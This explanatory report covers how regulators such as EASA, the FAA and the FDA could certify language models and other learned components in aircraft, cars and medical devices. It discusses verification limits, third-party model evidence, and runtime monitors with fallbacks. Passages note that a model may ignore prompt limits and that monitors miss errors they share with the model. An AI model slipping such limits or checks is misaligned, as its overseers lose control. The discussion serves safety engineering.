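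The calculation becomes harder when a neuron is zero for some inputs and positive for others. The first neuron does this for heights between 450 and 550 feet, where 500 − h runs from 50 to −50. The verifier can consider the two cases separately, which is exact, but 30 such neurons could produce 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Alternatively, it can replace the neuron's bent line with a straight upper limit. If x is the neuron's total before the cut-off at zero, and it lies between a negative value l and a positive value u, then

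max(0, x) ≤ u × (x − l) / (u − l)

At 500 feet, this allows any value up to 25 for the neuron, whose real value is 0. Such gaps accumulate from layer to layer and can make the final bound useless. Modern verifiers start with straight-line limits and split neurons into separate cases only where they need more precision.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of this kind for experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Engineers can define a dangerous situation in numbers because these networks have only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed.

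With pictures, researchers usually prove only that, for one labelled picture, no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter the network's answer. A proof for one picture of a runway does not cover the next picture, and it assumes that the original label was right.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers on shared problems. The largest network in the 2023 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and its problems involved very small changes to pictures. The competition also included image models built from transformers, the design behind most language models, but these had fewer than 100,000 weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, has about 100,000 times as many.

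Size is only one reason that proofs about language models are difficult. Attention multiplies activations by one another, which makes its outputs harder to bound than those of simple neurons. A proof about a whole generated paragraph would also have to cover every possible sequence of tokens. Researchers have proved that some small text classifiers assign the same label when words are replaced with listed synonyms, but a classifier produces only one label for each text.

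A proof may also not apply to the program that runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the program rounds its results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved. The applicant would have to include rounding in the proof or show that the rounding error is always smaller than the proved margin.

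### No formula for a safe answer

Faster computers and better methods may make size less of a problem, but the verifier will still need to know what to prove. Sherifi points out that formal verification needs well-defined requirements, which developers of learned components often don't have. Developers frequently use machine learning precisely because nobody can write the requirement down, such as which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian.

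The problem is worse for free text. Suppose a pilot asks a cockpit assistant what to do about an engine fire, and the assistant answers in 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. There are about 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers, and the verifier needs a rule that separates the safe ones from the rest.

"Shut down the left engine" is correct advice in some emergencies and disastrous in others, so a list of forbidden phrases would be easy to formalise but could not reliably identify dangerous answers. An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out, and whether an omission matters depends on the aircraft, the situation and what the pilot already knows. Experienced instructors might reasonably disagree about whether a short answer is safer than a complete one.

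Developers could use a second model as a judge and try to prove that it would score every answer at least 0.9. That property can be stated mathematically, but proving it would show that the answers are good only if the judge scores them correctly, and the judge has no specification either. The inputs are just as hard to specify, since nobody can list every way of asking about a fire.

They can specify parts of the task. For example, they might require each answer to cite a page in the current manual, or bar the system from sending any command outside an approved list. Ordinary software around the model can enforce both rules. If the assistant may only choose one of ten approved checklists, the requirement becomes a table of situations and permitted choices, and the system still has to recognise which situation applies. It is also easier to specify what code should do than what advice should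 say, so machine-checked proofs are more practical for code that a model writes.

### The comparison with medicines

Alex John London, however, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful evidence that a medical AI system is accurate and reliable can justify using it, even if nobody can explain its decisions. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

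The argument is a good answer to the claim that people should never rely on something they can't explain. Medicine has long used treatments that worked before anyone could explain them, although Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Explanations can also mislead. Many drugs with a convincing mechanism fail in trials, and a plausible label on a neuron might likewise give an assessor too much confidence.

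But regulators know much more about a medicine than how patients responded to it. The manufacturer has to document the ingredients, the production process and the checks on each batch, and to test the substance for toxicity before giving it to large numbers of people. The approval also covers stated doses and conditions. The closest equivalent in AI would be a model with fixed weights, full training records and narrowly defined operating conditions. Very few commercial language models fit that description.

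Trials also establish much weaker limits than aviation requires. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on that side effect's rate at about one patient in 1,000. Rarer or slower effects may appear only after approval. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those given a placebo.

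Regulators accept this uncertainty partly because an illness is already harming the patient. A drug with a one-in-1,000 risk of serious harm may be a good choice for someone with cancer and a bad one for someone with a mild headache. Airliners already fly very safely without a language model, so using one for a function that could cause a crash is more like taking the drug for a headache. The medical approach is better suited to an assistant whose mistakes have minor effects and are easy for the crew to notice. Its developer could support a modest claim with trials in realistic conditions and close monitoring after approval, even if nobody can explain how the model chooses its words.

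## How certification rules treat models the applicant did not train

A company that builds a cockpit assistant will probably start from a language model that someone else trained. Makers of aircraft and medical devices used third-party software long before language models existed, so the certification rules for both already cover components whose development history is partly unknown. An applicant may generally use such a component but has to supply any evidence its developer did not provide.

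### Software of unknown provenance

The medical software standard IEC 62304 uses the term *software of unknown provenance* (SOUP) for generally available software that was not developed for medical devices, and for previously developed software that lacks adequate development records. Operating systems and databases are typical examples. An open-weight language model usually fits both descriptions.

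A manufacturer may use SOUP even in a device whose failure could kill a patient. For an infusion pump, it would have to:

- state what the component must do in the pump, and what hardware and software the component needs
- record the component's name, supplier and exact version
- check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could lead to a hazard
- assess every update before adopting it

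A language model causes the most trouble with the list of known faults. A database supplier might report that one version loses a record when two users save at the same moment, and the pump's manufacturer can check whether that could ever happen in the pump. The developer of a language model typically warns that it may give inaccurate answers, but doesn't say when. With a hosted model, the manufacturer may not even be able to record the exact version.

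When manufacturers assign software a safety class under IEC 62304, they assume that the software will fail and count only the protections outside it. Good test results for a language model would therefore not lower its class, but a mechanical limit on the dose a device delivers could.

DO-178C is stricter, requiring off-the-shelf software in an aircraft to meet the same objectives as software written for that aircraft. If the supplier's records fall short, the applicant has to fill the gaps, sometimes by *reverse engineering*, which means working back from the finished code to its requirements and design. EASA's 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) also allows reverse engineering when an applicant moves a learned component to a higher assurance level and finds records missing. Reverse engineering works for code because engineers can read what each line does, but they can't work back from a model's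 weights to its training data.

### Service history and frequent updates

DO-178C also lets an applicant claim some credit for software's past use in service. The authority looks at how long the software has run, how often it has failed, and whether it ran in conditions similar to those of the new use. It also considers how reliably users reported problems and how much the software changed during that time.

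Frequent model changes can make this evidence almost useless. Suppose 500 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year with the same assistant, for a total of 1.5 million hours a year. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would need 300,000 failure-free hours, or about ten weeks, to support the Level C target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The Level B target of 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million hours, or 20 years. If the developer replaces the model every six months, each version flies at most 750,000 hours, which can't support a claim better than 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, even if the fleet flies for decades.

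To rely on the old version's record, the applicant would have to show that the new version is similar enough. For conventional code, a change impact analysis can show which functions an edit does not affect. Retraining can shift weights throughout a model, so the applicant has no comparable way to show that the ability to recognise an engine fire is unaffected.

A model's popularity doesn't help much with certification either. Millions of people may use it every day, but few ask about hydraulic failures, and hardly anyone reports a wrong answer in a form that an authority could use.

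Carmakers have larger fleets. The car safety standard ISO 26262 allows a "proven in use" argument, which requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident for the strictest grade. This is lower than the three billion hours calculated earlier for aircraft because the standard requires 70% confidence instead of 95%. A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate those 1.2 billion hours in a little over three years, if nobody changed the component in a way that affected its safety.

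### An open-weight model under EASA's 2024 objectives

Issue 02 contains specific objectives for reused models, both open source and commercial. It classes large language models as "hybrid AI", which it leaves to later issues, so an applicant could not simply rely on Issue 02 for a language model. Applying it to one is still useful because it covers the development process objective by objective.

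Suppose the assistant's only job is to display one of the aircraft's 120 approved checklists when the crew describe a problem in their own words. The pilots decide whether it is the right one. The safety assessment finds that a wrong suggestion would have only minor effects, so the assistant is at Level D. The applicant downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights and plans to compress it for the aircraft's computer.

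Under Objective RU-01, the applicant must carry out an impact assessment before building the model into anything. This means comparing the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the new application needs, and checking the technical documentation, the required development level and any legal restrictions. Legal restrictions could end the project early. For example, Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3 prohibits uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of "transportation technologies".

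If the licence permits the use, the next difficulty is comparing the conditions the model was trained for with those in which the applicant will use it. EASA warns that a model may perform poorly outside the task and conditions it was trained for. A runway detector comes with a declared range of visibility and runway types, which the applicant can compare with the conditions it expects. The developer of a general-purpose language model trained it to continue text of almost any kind and declared no such range.

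RU-02 calls for a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the component's requirements and architecture. The applicant can measure whether the model fits in memory, answers within two seconds and accepts a long enough description, and can also test it on checklist questions. Published scores on tests of school mathematics or general knowledge are poor evidence that a model can distinguish a fuel leak from a faulty fuel gauge.

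The table covers these objectives and the main ones that follow. The codes beginning with LM are EASA's learning-management objectives.

| EASA objective | Evidence the applicant can get | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (RU-01) | Licence, architecture, published test scores | The conditions the developer trained the model for |
| Functional analysis (RU-02) | Speed, memory use and trials on checklist questions | A specification of what the model should do |
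| Deactivating unused functions (RU-03) | Control over the model's inputs and outputs | A list of its functions, and a switch for each |
| New test set | Questions that pilots write and label | Proof that the training data held nothing similar |
| Training process (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | The developer's technical report | Usually the training data and details of the process |
| Tests of the trained model (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | The applicant's own tests of the weights | A way to cover every wording |
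| Configuration management (CM-01) | Stored weights, a checksum and the applicant's test set | The original training and validation data |

If an applicant uses an off-the-shelf model unchanged, EASA expects only a test set, so the applicant doesn't need its own training data. Among other requirements, the tests must cover all pairs of operating conditions. If the applicant distinguishes 120 kinds of problem, 10 styles of wording, 8 phases of flight and 5 groups of accents, there are 48,000 combinations of all four. Covering every pair means each kind of problem appears at least once with each style of wording, each phase of flight and so on. That takes at least 120 × 10 = 1,200 questions, which a team of pilots could write and label.

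These 1,200 questions wouldn't establish a failure rate, because the testers chose them for coverage. If crews consulted the assistant once per flight hour, the Level D target would allow one wrong suggestion in 1,000. To support that rate, testers would need to ask about 3,000 more questions, sampled as they would occur in service, and see no failures.

The LM objectives on training are harder to meet. They include documenting the training environment, setting numerical limits on how much worse the model may do on new data, and assessing whether a small change in the training data would have produced a very different model. EASA lets the applicant use the supplier's documentation to show that these objectives are met. If that documentation is insufficient, the applicant would have to meet the objectives itself, for training that another company carried out.

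The credit is therefore useful only if the developer kept good records and shares them, which makes a fully open model such as Olmo 3 a better candidate. EASA also scales its objectives to the assurance level, so a Level D applicant might not have to close every gap.

EASA calls fine-tuning *transfer learning* and applies all the learning objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 to it, along with nearly all the data management objectives. RU-02 and RU-03 still apply to the original model. The applicant has good records of its own fine-tuning, but Issue 02 doesn't repeat the general offer of credit for the supplier's documents, except for explaining the model's results. An applicant may therefore face more objectives after adapting a model to its task than if it had left it unchanged, even though the adapted model is probably safer.

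### Switching off what the model isn't for

RU-03 requires the applicant to analyse the functions it won't use and prepare to deactivate them. The idea comes from conventional software. One program may serve several types of aircraft, and DO-178C lets the developer keep features that a given type doesn't need if the developer shows they can't run by accident. For example, the program might identify the aircraft type from a wired connector. Some vision models are almost as easy to divide. If a model has separate final layers for runways, aircraft and ground vehicles, the applicant can delete the layer for vehicles.

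A language model uses largely the same weights to translate a menu, write a poem and match a description to a checklist. Nobody wrote a list of its functions, and users often find abilities that the developer hadn't planned, so the applicant can't be sure that its analysis of the model's functions is complete.

The unused functions can also be similar to the one the applicant wants. The model's training data may include manuals for several airliners, and two types may need different checklists for what sounds like the same air-conditioning fault. If the applicant wants answers for only one type, answering for the other is an unused function, but both probably rely on the same general ability to interpret a pilot's description.

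The applicant could use the prompt to tell the model to discuss only this aircraft, but the model might not comply. The applicant could also train the model to refuse or forget other subjects, though the experiments by Shone and Dunlap suggest that this may hide the knowledge without removing it. A filter that accepts only the 120 valid checklist numbers would reliably stop poems and menus, but it would still accept a valid number for the wrong checklist.

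A more thorough option is to replace the model's final layer, which scores perhaps 128,000 tokens, with one that scores only the 120 checklists and a "none of these" option. The model could then no longer write text. This is the most convincing way to satisfy RU-03, but the applicant would have to train the new layer. That is transfer learning, so the additional learning objectives would apply.

Compliance with RU-03 depends largely on what counts as a function. If a function is anything the component can do to the rest of the aircraft, the replaced layer comes close to complying, and the remaining risk is a wrong choice of checklist, which the applicant can test for. If a function is anything the weights can compute, probably no general-purpose model could comply. The first reading seems more sensible at Level D, where a wrong suggestion has minor effects. At a higher level, an assessor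 might reasonably want to know how the model's training on other aircraft affects its choice.

### Reusing a model after its first approval

An applicant has an easier start if an authority has already approved the model in another product. Issue 02 distinguishes four kinds of change, much as DO-178C does for previously developed software:

- a new installation, such as another airport for a system approved at one airport
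- a new function, such as detecting drones with a model approved for detecting aircraft
- a new development environment, such as a later version of the training software
- a new computer to run the model on

Almost every objective applies again when a model is given a new function. If the model moves to a new computer, EASA expects no change in the learning objectives, so the applicant can take credit for the earlier work on data and training. It still has to repeat the objectives for implementing the model. Repeating them makes sense for a language model too, because rounding differs between chips, but a developer would have to test whether the differences ever change the chosen checklist.

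This credit depends on records from the previous approval, so applicants cannot use it for a model that no authority has approved, even if many people use that model. The credit could eventually make one well-documented language model attractive to several manufacturers, because the first approval would produce much of the evidence that the others need.

### EASA's proposals since 2024

EASA's position on language models has started to change. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's Proposed Issue 03, reports that these chapters explicitly bring large language models into scope. According to the post, they also open "a cautious door" to off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. EASA's announcement of the paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, doesn't mention language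 models.

The post doesn't give the limits, so readers can't tell from it whether the checklist assistant would pass at Level D. According to the post, EASA might lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, although never for the most catastrophic failures. The paper also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations to gather experience. For the checklist assistant, that could mean recording its suggestions on real flights without showing them to the pilots. This would produce realistic test questions and a service history before anyone relied on the answers, but only for the version that ran.

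The binding rules are further behind. EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, applies to systems that assist people or work with them. The proposal leaves hybrid and generative systems for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

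Both exclusions could affect a language model. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give language models as an example of hybrid AI. An applicant could point out that the checklist assistant no longer generates text once its final layer is replaced, and ask EASA to treat it as an ordinary classifier. The objection would be that nearly all of its weights still come from a generative model with undocumented training data.

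In the meantime, EASA can set conditions for individual projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how it does this for early applications, using the concept paper's objectives. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, so they know the process from the applicant's side. They write that EASA expects a learned component to meet its assigned level in full, even if it is only part of a larger system.

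### The industry standard and the FAA's approach

Aviation authorities usually prefer to endorse a standard that industry and regulators wrote together, as they did with DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning has two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has worked on it since 2019. The draft went out for consultation in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and at that time SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026. It is still a draft in early December, and the committee's page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE's *WG-114*). Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

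The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA worried the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and that the FAA thought it focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished model.

The FAA's objection could help an applicant with a borrowed model, who can examine the finished model but not the process. The agency has told industry that it wants requirements and evidence on six characteristics:

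- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

With the weights and a good test set, the applicant could measure most of these for the checklist assistant. It could not measure data coverage this way, because data coverage is meant to define the intended behaviour through the data used to build the model. Focusing on the finished product therefore reduces the applicant's dependence on the original developer but does not end it.

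The FAA has already agreed to a method of compliance for one learned component, a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. The pilot remains in control, and the function is at Level D. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then recorded the method in an *issue paper*, a document that sets out how one project will comply where the existing rules don't fit.

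This shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network. It is weaker evidence that they can accommodate an off-the-shelf model, because Collins could describe how its engineers collected the data and trained the network. The network also replaced a known algorithm, and that algorithm gives a correct output for any test input. The checklist assistant has the same low assurance level, but its applicant has much less evidence.

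### Cars and industrial equipment

Carmakers may also reuse a software component under ISO 26262 if they can specify what it does, test it against that specification and account for its known faults. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the approach to AI and covers the whole life of an AI component, including its data sets and monitoring after release. The manufacturer has to present an *assurance argument*, a chain of claims and evidence showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

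A carmaker that orders a pedestrian detector can write data requirements into the contract, and suppliers are used to building parts to a customer's specification. It has no such contract when it downloads a language model. It can still describe the missing data in its assurance argument, but must then explain why the remaining evidence is enough.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 cross-industry report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes, which help show how far a given model is from meeting existing safety standards. Class I can meet the standards. Class II can't fully meet the standards, but engineers can identify the properties that matter and methods to demonstrate them. For Class III, no such set of properties and methods is known. The three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to build on the report with requirements, guidance and examples.

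A language model that writes free advice would probably belong in Class III. The version that can only pick a checklist more plausibly belongs in Class II, because the applicant can define a wrong answer and measure how often it occurs. Under the report, the level of scrutiny also depends on how a system uses AI, so the same model would need less if it had no influence on a safety function.

### Medical devices and NASA projects

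The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has guidance on off-the-shelf software. It defines this as generally available software whose life cycle the device maker can't claim to control completely. For the more hazardous uses, the FDA wants assurance that the supplier's development methods were adequate, and recommends an audit of the supplier. If the device maker can't arrange an audit and the remaining hazard is serious, the FDA warns that the software may be unsuitable for the device.

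That is clearer than most rules on missing records. For a device built on a language model, secret training methods would not necessarily rule out certification if the device were low-risk, but could if it set a drug dose. A large hospital supplier might persuade a model developer to accept an audit, but a small company probably could not.

The FDA has more experience with AI than aviation authorities, though mostly with narrow systems such as those that read medical images. By November 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. It had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health when its advisers met that month to discuss them.

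The FDA also allows for updates through a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that retrains its own model on new scans every year. A company that uses a hosted language model may not know what its provider will change, so it would struggle to write a specific enough plan.

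NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* directly addresses open-weight models, fine-tuned models and models reached through a provider's service. It recommends limiting AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. It also says there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles. A project may still propose such a use if it can explain why it needs AI and whether anything else will check the AI's actions.

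NASA's software rules require projects to test off-the-shelf and open-source components to the same level as custom software for the intended use. An applicant can meet this requirement for a model it did not train. But under the guidance, projects should also record where every data set came from and be able to recreate their models, which is rarely possible with an open-weight release.

NASA handles updates in almost the opposite way to aviation. It wants projects to design systems so that they can routinely replace a model or provider, with a plan for returning to the previous version. This is sensible for ground software that depends on commercial services. An aircraft maker could use the same modular design, but it would have to verify each replacement, and every change would interrupt the service history.

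### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies across industries. It classes an AI system as high-risk if, for example, the system is a safety component of a product that needs independent approval under certain EU laws. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document its design, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. The provider also has to show that the system has suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

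The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to systems for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its high-risk requirements more directly to medical devices than to aircraft. For aircraft, Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI have to take those requirements into account, which is why EASA drafted NPA 2025-07.

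The data quality requirements do not expressly exempt models trained by another company, so a device maker could be responsible for the quality of data it has never seen. The Act helps somewhat by requiring suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance they will provide. It exempts most free and open-source components from this duty, but not general-purpose AI models.

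A written agreement needs two parties, and someone who downloads weights from a public website usually gets only a standard licence, which normally disclaims all warranties. A device maker that wants the developer's help will probably have to negotiate a contract, and the free model may then not be much cheaper than a commercial one.

### A proposed certificate for language-model applications

None of these rules was written mainly for language models. A research group led from the University of Milan proposes a scheme designed for them in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026). The group argues that existing methods assume predictable software. An assessor normally defines a property, such as confidentiality, and a set of tests for it, and the software passes if it gives the expected results. But a language model's answers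 vary, and the meaning of a property can change with the task. "Robustness" might mean resisting deliberate attacks in one application and coping with harmless changes of wording in another.

They distinguish three kinds of application. In the simplest, a person uses the model's answer directly, as with a chatbot. In the second, the model produces something that other software uses, such as computer code. In the third, the model chooses the best of several given actions and so drives the application's behaviour. The checklist assistant is close to the third kind, although the pilots make the final decision.

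Each certificate under the scheme covers a particular behaviour of the application. The assessor represents that behaviour as a *hypergraph*, a network diagram in which one link can join more than two points, and uses the diagram to decide what evidence to collect. The evidence may come from the model's original training, its adaptation or its use. For example, to certify that the assistant does not reveal one airline's confidential procedures to another, an assessor might examine the fine-tuning data, the prompt's instructions and the finished system's answers.

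Bena and colleagues tested the scheme on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems, where a mistake would be far less serious than an aircraft crash. They certify *non-functional* properties, such as security, privacy and fairness, which describe how an application behaves apart from whether it performs its main task correctly. The assistant could earn a privacy certificate and still show the wrong checklist for an engine fire. It would also need an assurance level and evidence of how often it fails.

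The scheme doesn't solve the problem of missing records either. Bena and colleagues consider the original training data of language models too large to assess in practice, even when the developer releases everything. That is a little too pessimistic, since researchers have searched Olmo 3's data for test questions. But searching for known text falls far short of the review of completeness and accuracy that EASA describes. For the checklist assistant, the applicant could do that review only for the data it added itself.

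## Certifying the surrounding system or the output instead of the model

The checklist assistant stays at Level D because it only makes suggestions and a wrong one has minor effects. An applicant who wants a model to do something more serious, but can't get enough evidence about the model, can rely on it less in two ways. The applicant can surround the model with conventionally certified components that stop a bad output from doing much harm, or use it only to produce things that somebody can check, such as computer code, and then have the result certified.

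### A monitor and a fallback

In the first design, the model proposes a command and a *runtime monitor*, a separate and much simpler program, checks it. If the command fails the check, a simple *fallback* takes over. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had a similar system since 2014, but it monitors the pilot's flying instead of a model's commands. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up.

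Suppose a learned autopilot controls the descent of a small cargo aircraft, and the fallback levels the aircraft out. The monitor has to act while there is still enough height to do that. The height the aircraft loses before it levels out is

height lost = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the fastest descent speed the model could cause before the fallback takes effect, t is the delay in switching over, and a is the upward acceleration during the recovery. At 50 feet per second, with a delay of one second and an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared (about a quarter of normal gravity), the aircraft loses 50 + 156 = 206 feet. With a margin of 100 feet, the monitor must take over at 306 feet or higher.

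This calculation doesn't use the model's weights or training data. A certifier can check the formula, and developers can test the program that applies it, just as they can test the 500-foot warning.

The safety assessment can also take the monitor into account. Under ARP4754, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, if two independent components would both have to fail to cause a catastrophic failure, one can be assigned Level A and the other a level as low as C. This can lower the level required of the model, but EASA expects a learned component to meet its assigned level in full, and even Level C is hard for a language model to meet.

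Some developers seek the same protection by telling the model in its prompt what it must not do. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, point out that nobody can enforce a prompt. They argue that a generative model with an external checker is only a "proposal mechanism", and that separate rules must govern what happens to its proposals. They do not test this design argument with an experiment, but it fits how aviation already treats components that might fail.

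### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) found every error a set of networks could make and stored the corrections in advance, whereas a monitor normally catches errors as they happen.

The networks imitate ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs at least four. A current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can store roughly the same advice in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could send the pilots towards the other aircraft.

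A Safety Net combines the network with a second, smaller table:

1. Train the network to reproduce the advice in the original table.
2. Run every situation in the table through the network and compare the answers.
3. Put each situation that the network got wrong into the second table, with the right answer.
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest one in the original table. If it is in the second table, use the stored answer, and otherwise use the network's.

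Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. One system tells pilots to turn, and the other tells them to climb or descend.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size, including the second table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
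| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

With the corrections included, both systems matched the original tables in every situation. A less accurate network would also have reached 100%, because the second table would have contained more corrections.

Christensen and colleagues could reasonably train and test the networks on the same data because the data contain every input that the networks will ever receive. Normally, this would make the test worthless. EASA wants applicants to limit how much worse a learned component may perform on new data, but this one never receives any. An assessor has the complete training data and doesn't need to understand the weights. Rounding on the aircraft's computer might still change an answer where two scores are close, so the applicant should repeat the whole check on that computer. At the desktop speed, that would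 take less than half an hour.

The study is less convincing about memory. It compares its Safety Nets with the four gigabytes that ACAS X needs, but the simplified systems cover far fewer situations. A plain list of the right advice for each of their situations, at one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing or descending. Each list would be smaller than the corresponding Safety Net and would need no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would cut the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could also be packed more tightly. The networks may save space at full scale, where one part of the turning system would have about 1.2 billion situations instead of 53,792, but nobody has built that version yet.

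The guarantee also covers only the situations in the table. The table has 65 values for the other aircraft's relative altitude across a range of 16,000 feet, or one every 250 feet on average. When a real encounter falls between these values, the system gives the advice for the nearest entry, whereas the original systems blend the scores of neighbouring entries. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that used formal proofs to cover whole regions between the entries, but only for a small part of the input range.

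The method therefore suits a function with a limited number of possible inputs and a known right answer for each. A language model has far too many possible inputs. The developers could make the crew choose from fixed menus, which would leave few enough inputs to check, but a plain table could then select the checklist without a language model.

### Why a number is easier to bound than advice

Most monitors can work without the right answer. The one on the cargo aircraft only has to detect a dangerous descent, which it can do because the command is a number with a known physical effect. If descending at 50 feet per second is safe at a given height, so is descending at 40. The monitor can also replace a command that is too large with the largest safe one before the aircraft moves.

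None of this works for a paragraph of advice. "Now shut down the left engine" and "Do not shut down the left engine" share most of their words but mean opposite things, and a monitor has no nearest safe sentence to substitute. The effect of the advice depends on what the pilot understands and does next, and the monitor can't retract the advice once the pilot has read it.

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by having the model fill in a form instead of writing prose. Suppose the model enters "action: shut down" and "engine: left". A conventional program can compare these entries with the engine instruments and withhold the advice if the left engine is healthy and the right one has lost power. This check would be useful even without AI. In 2015, the crew of TransAsia Flight 235 shut down their working engine after the other one failed, and the aircraft crashed in Taipei.

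The form protects the crew only against errors that the instruments can reveal. If the assistant also explains its advice in free text, the developers have to make sure the explanation can't contradict the form.

### When a monitor doesn't help

Some functions have no safe fallback. Pulling up is a safe fallback for a fighter jet because there is nearly always room above it. A driverless car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing may be worse than carrying on. Developers sometimes name the human operator as the fallback, which helps only if the person has time to understand the situation and act.

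A monitor can also end up as complex as the model. To detect that a camera system has missed a pedestrian, the monitor has to look for pedestrians itself. A radar that brakes for any object ahead is simpler, but it may also brake for a drain cover. If the developers use a second neural network as the monitor, such as a language model that checks another language model's advice, they have to certify that network too, with all the same problems.

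Even a small share of errors that affect both the model and its monitor can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one such command in a million. If the failures are independent, dangerous commands get through at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, as in the FAA's example of two parts. Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous commands come from a faulty altimeter that also misleads the monitor. The monitor misses all of those, so the rate rises to at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or ten thousand times the target. A better monitor would still miss these commands if it used the same altimeter, so it would need a separate one.

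A very cautious monitor would interrupt many safe flights. Each unnecessary switch to the fallback carries some risk, and crews may learn to ignore a system that keeps interrupting them. The current collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, often gives false alerts, and reducing them is one aim of ACAS X.

### Approving the output instead of the tool

A model that helps engineers on the ground is easier to deal with, because nobody has to use its output straight away. EASA's September 2026 statement that fully and independently verified tools may need no approval follows an older principle. Under DO-178C, a tool needs *qualification*, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, only if the developers use it to replace or automate a required step and don't verify its output. A companion standard, DO-330, has five qualification levels, with TQL-1 the strictest:

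| What a fault in the tool could do | Software at Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where the developers also use the tool to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

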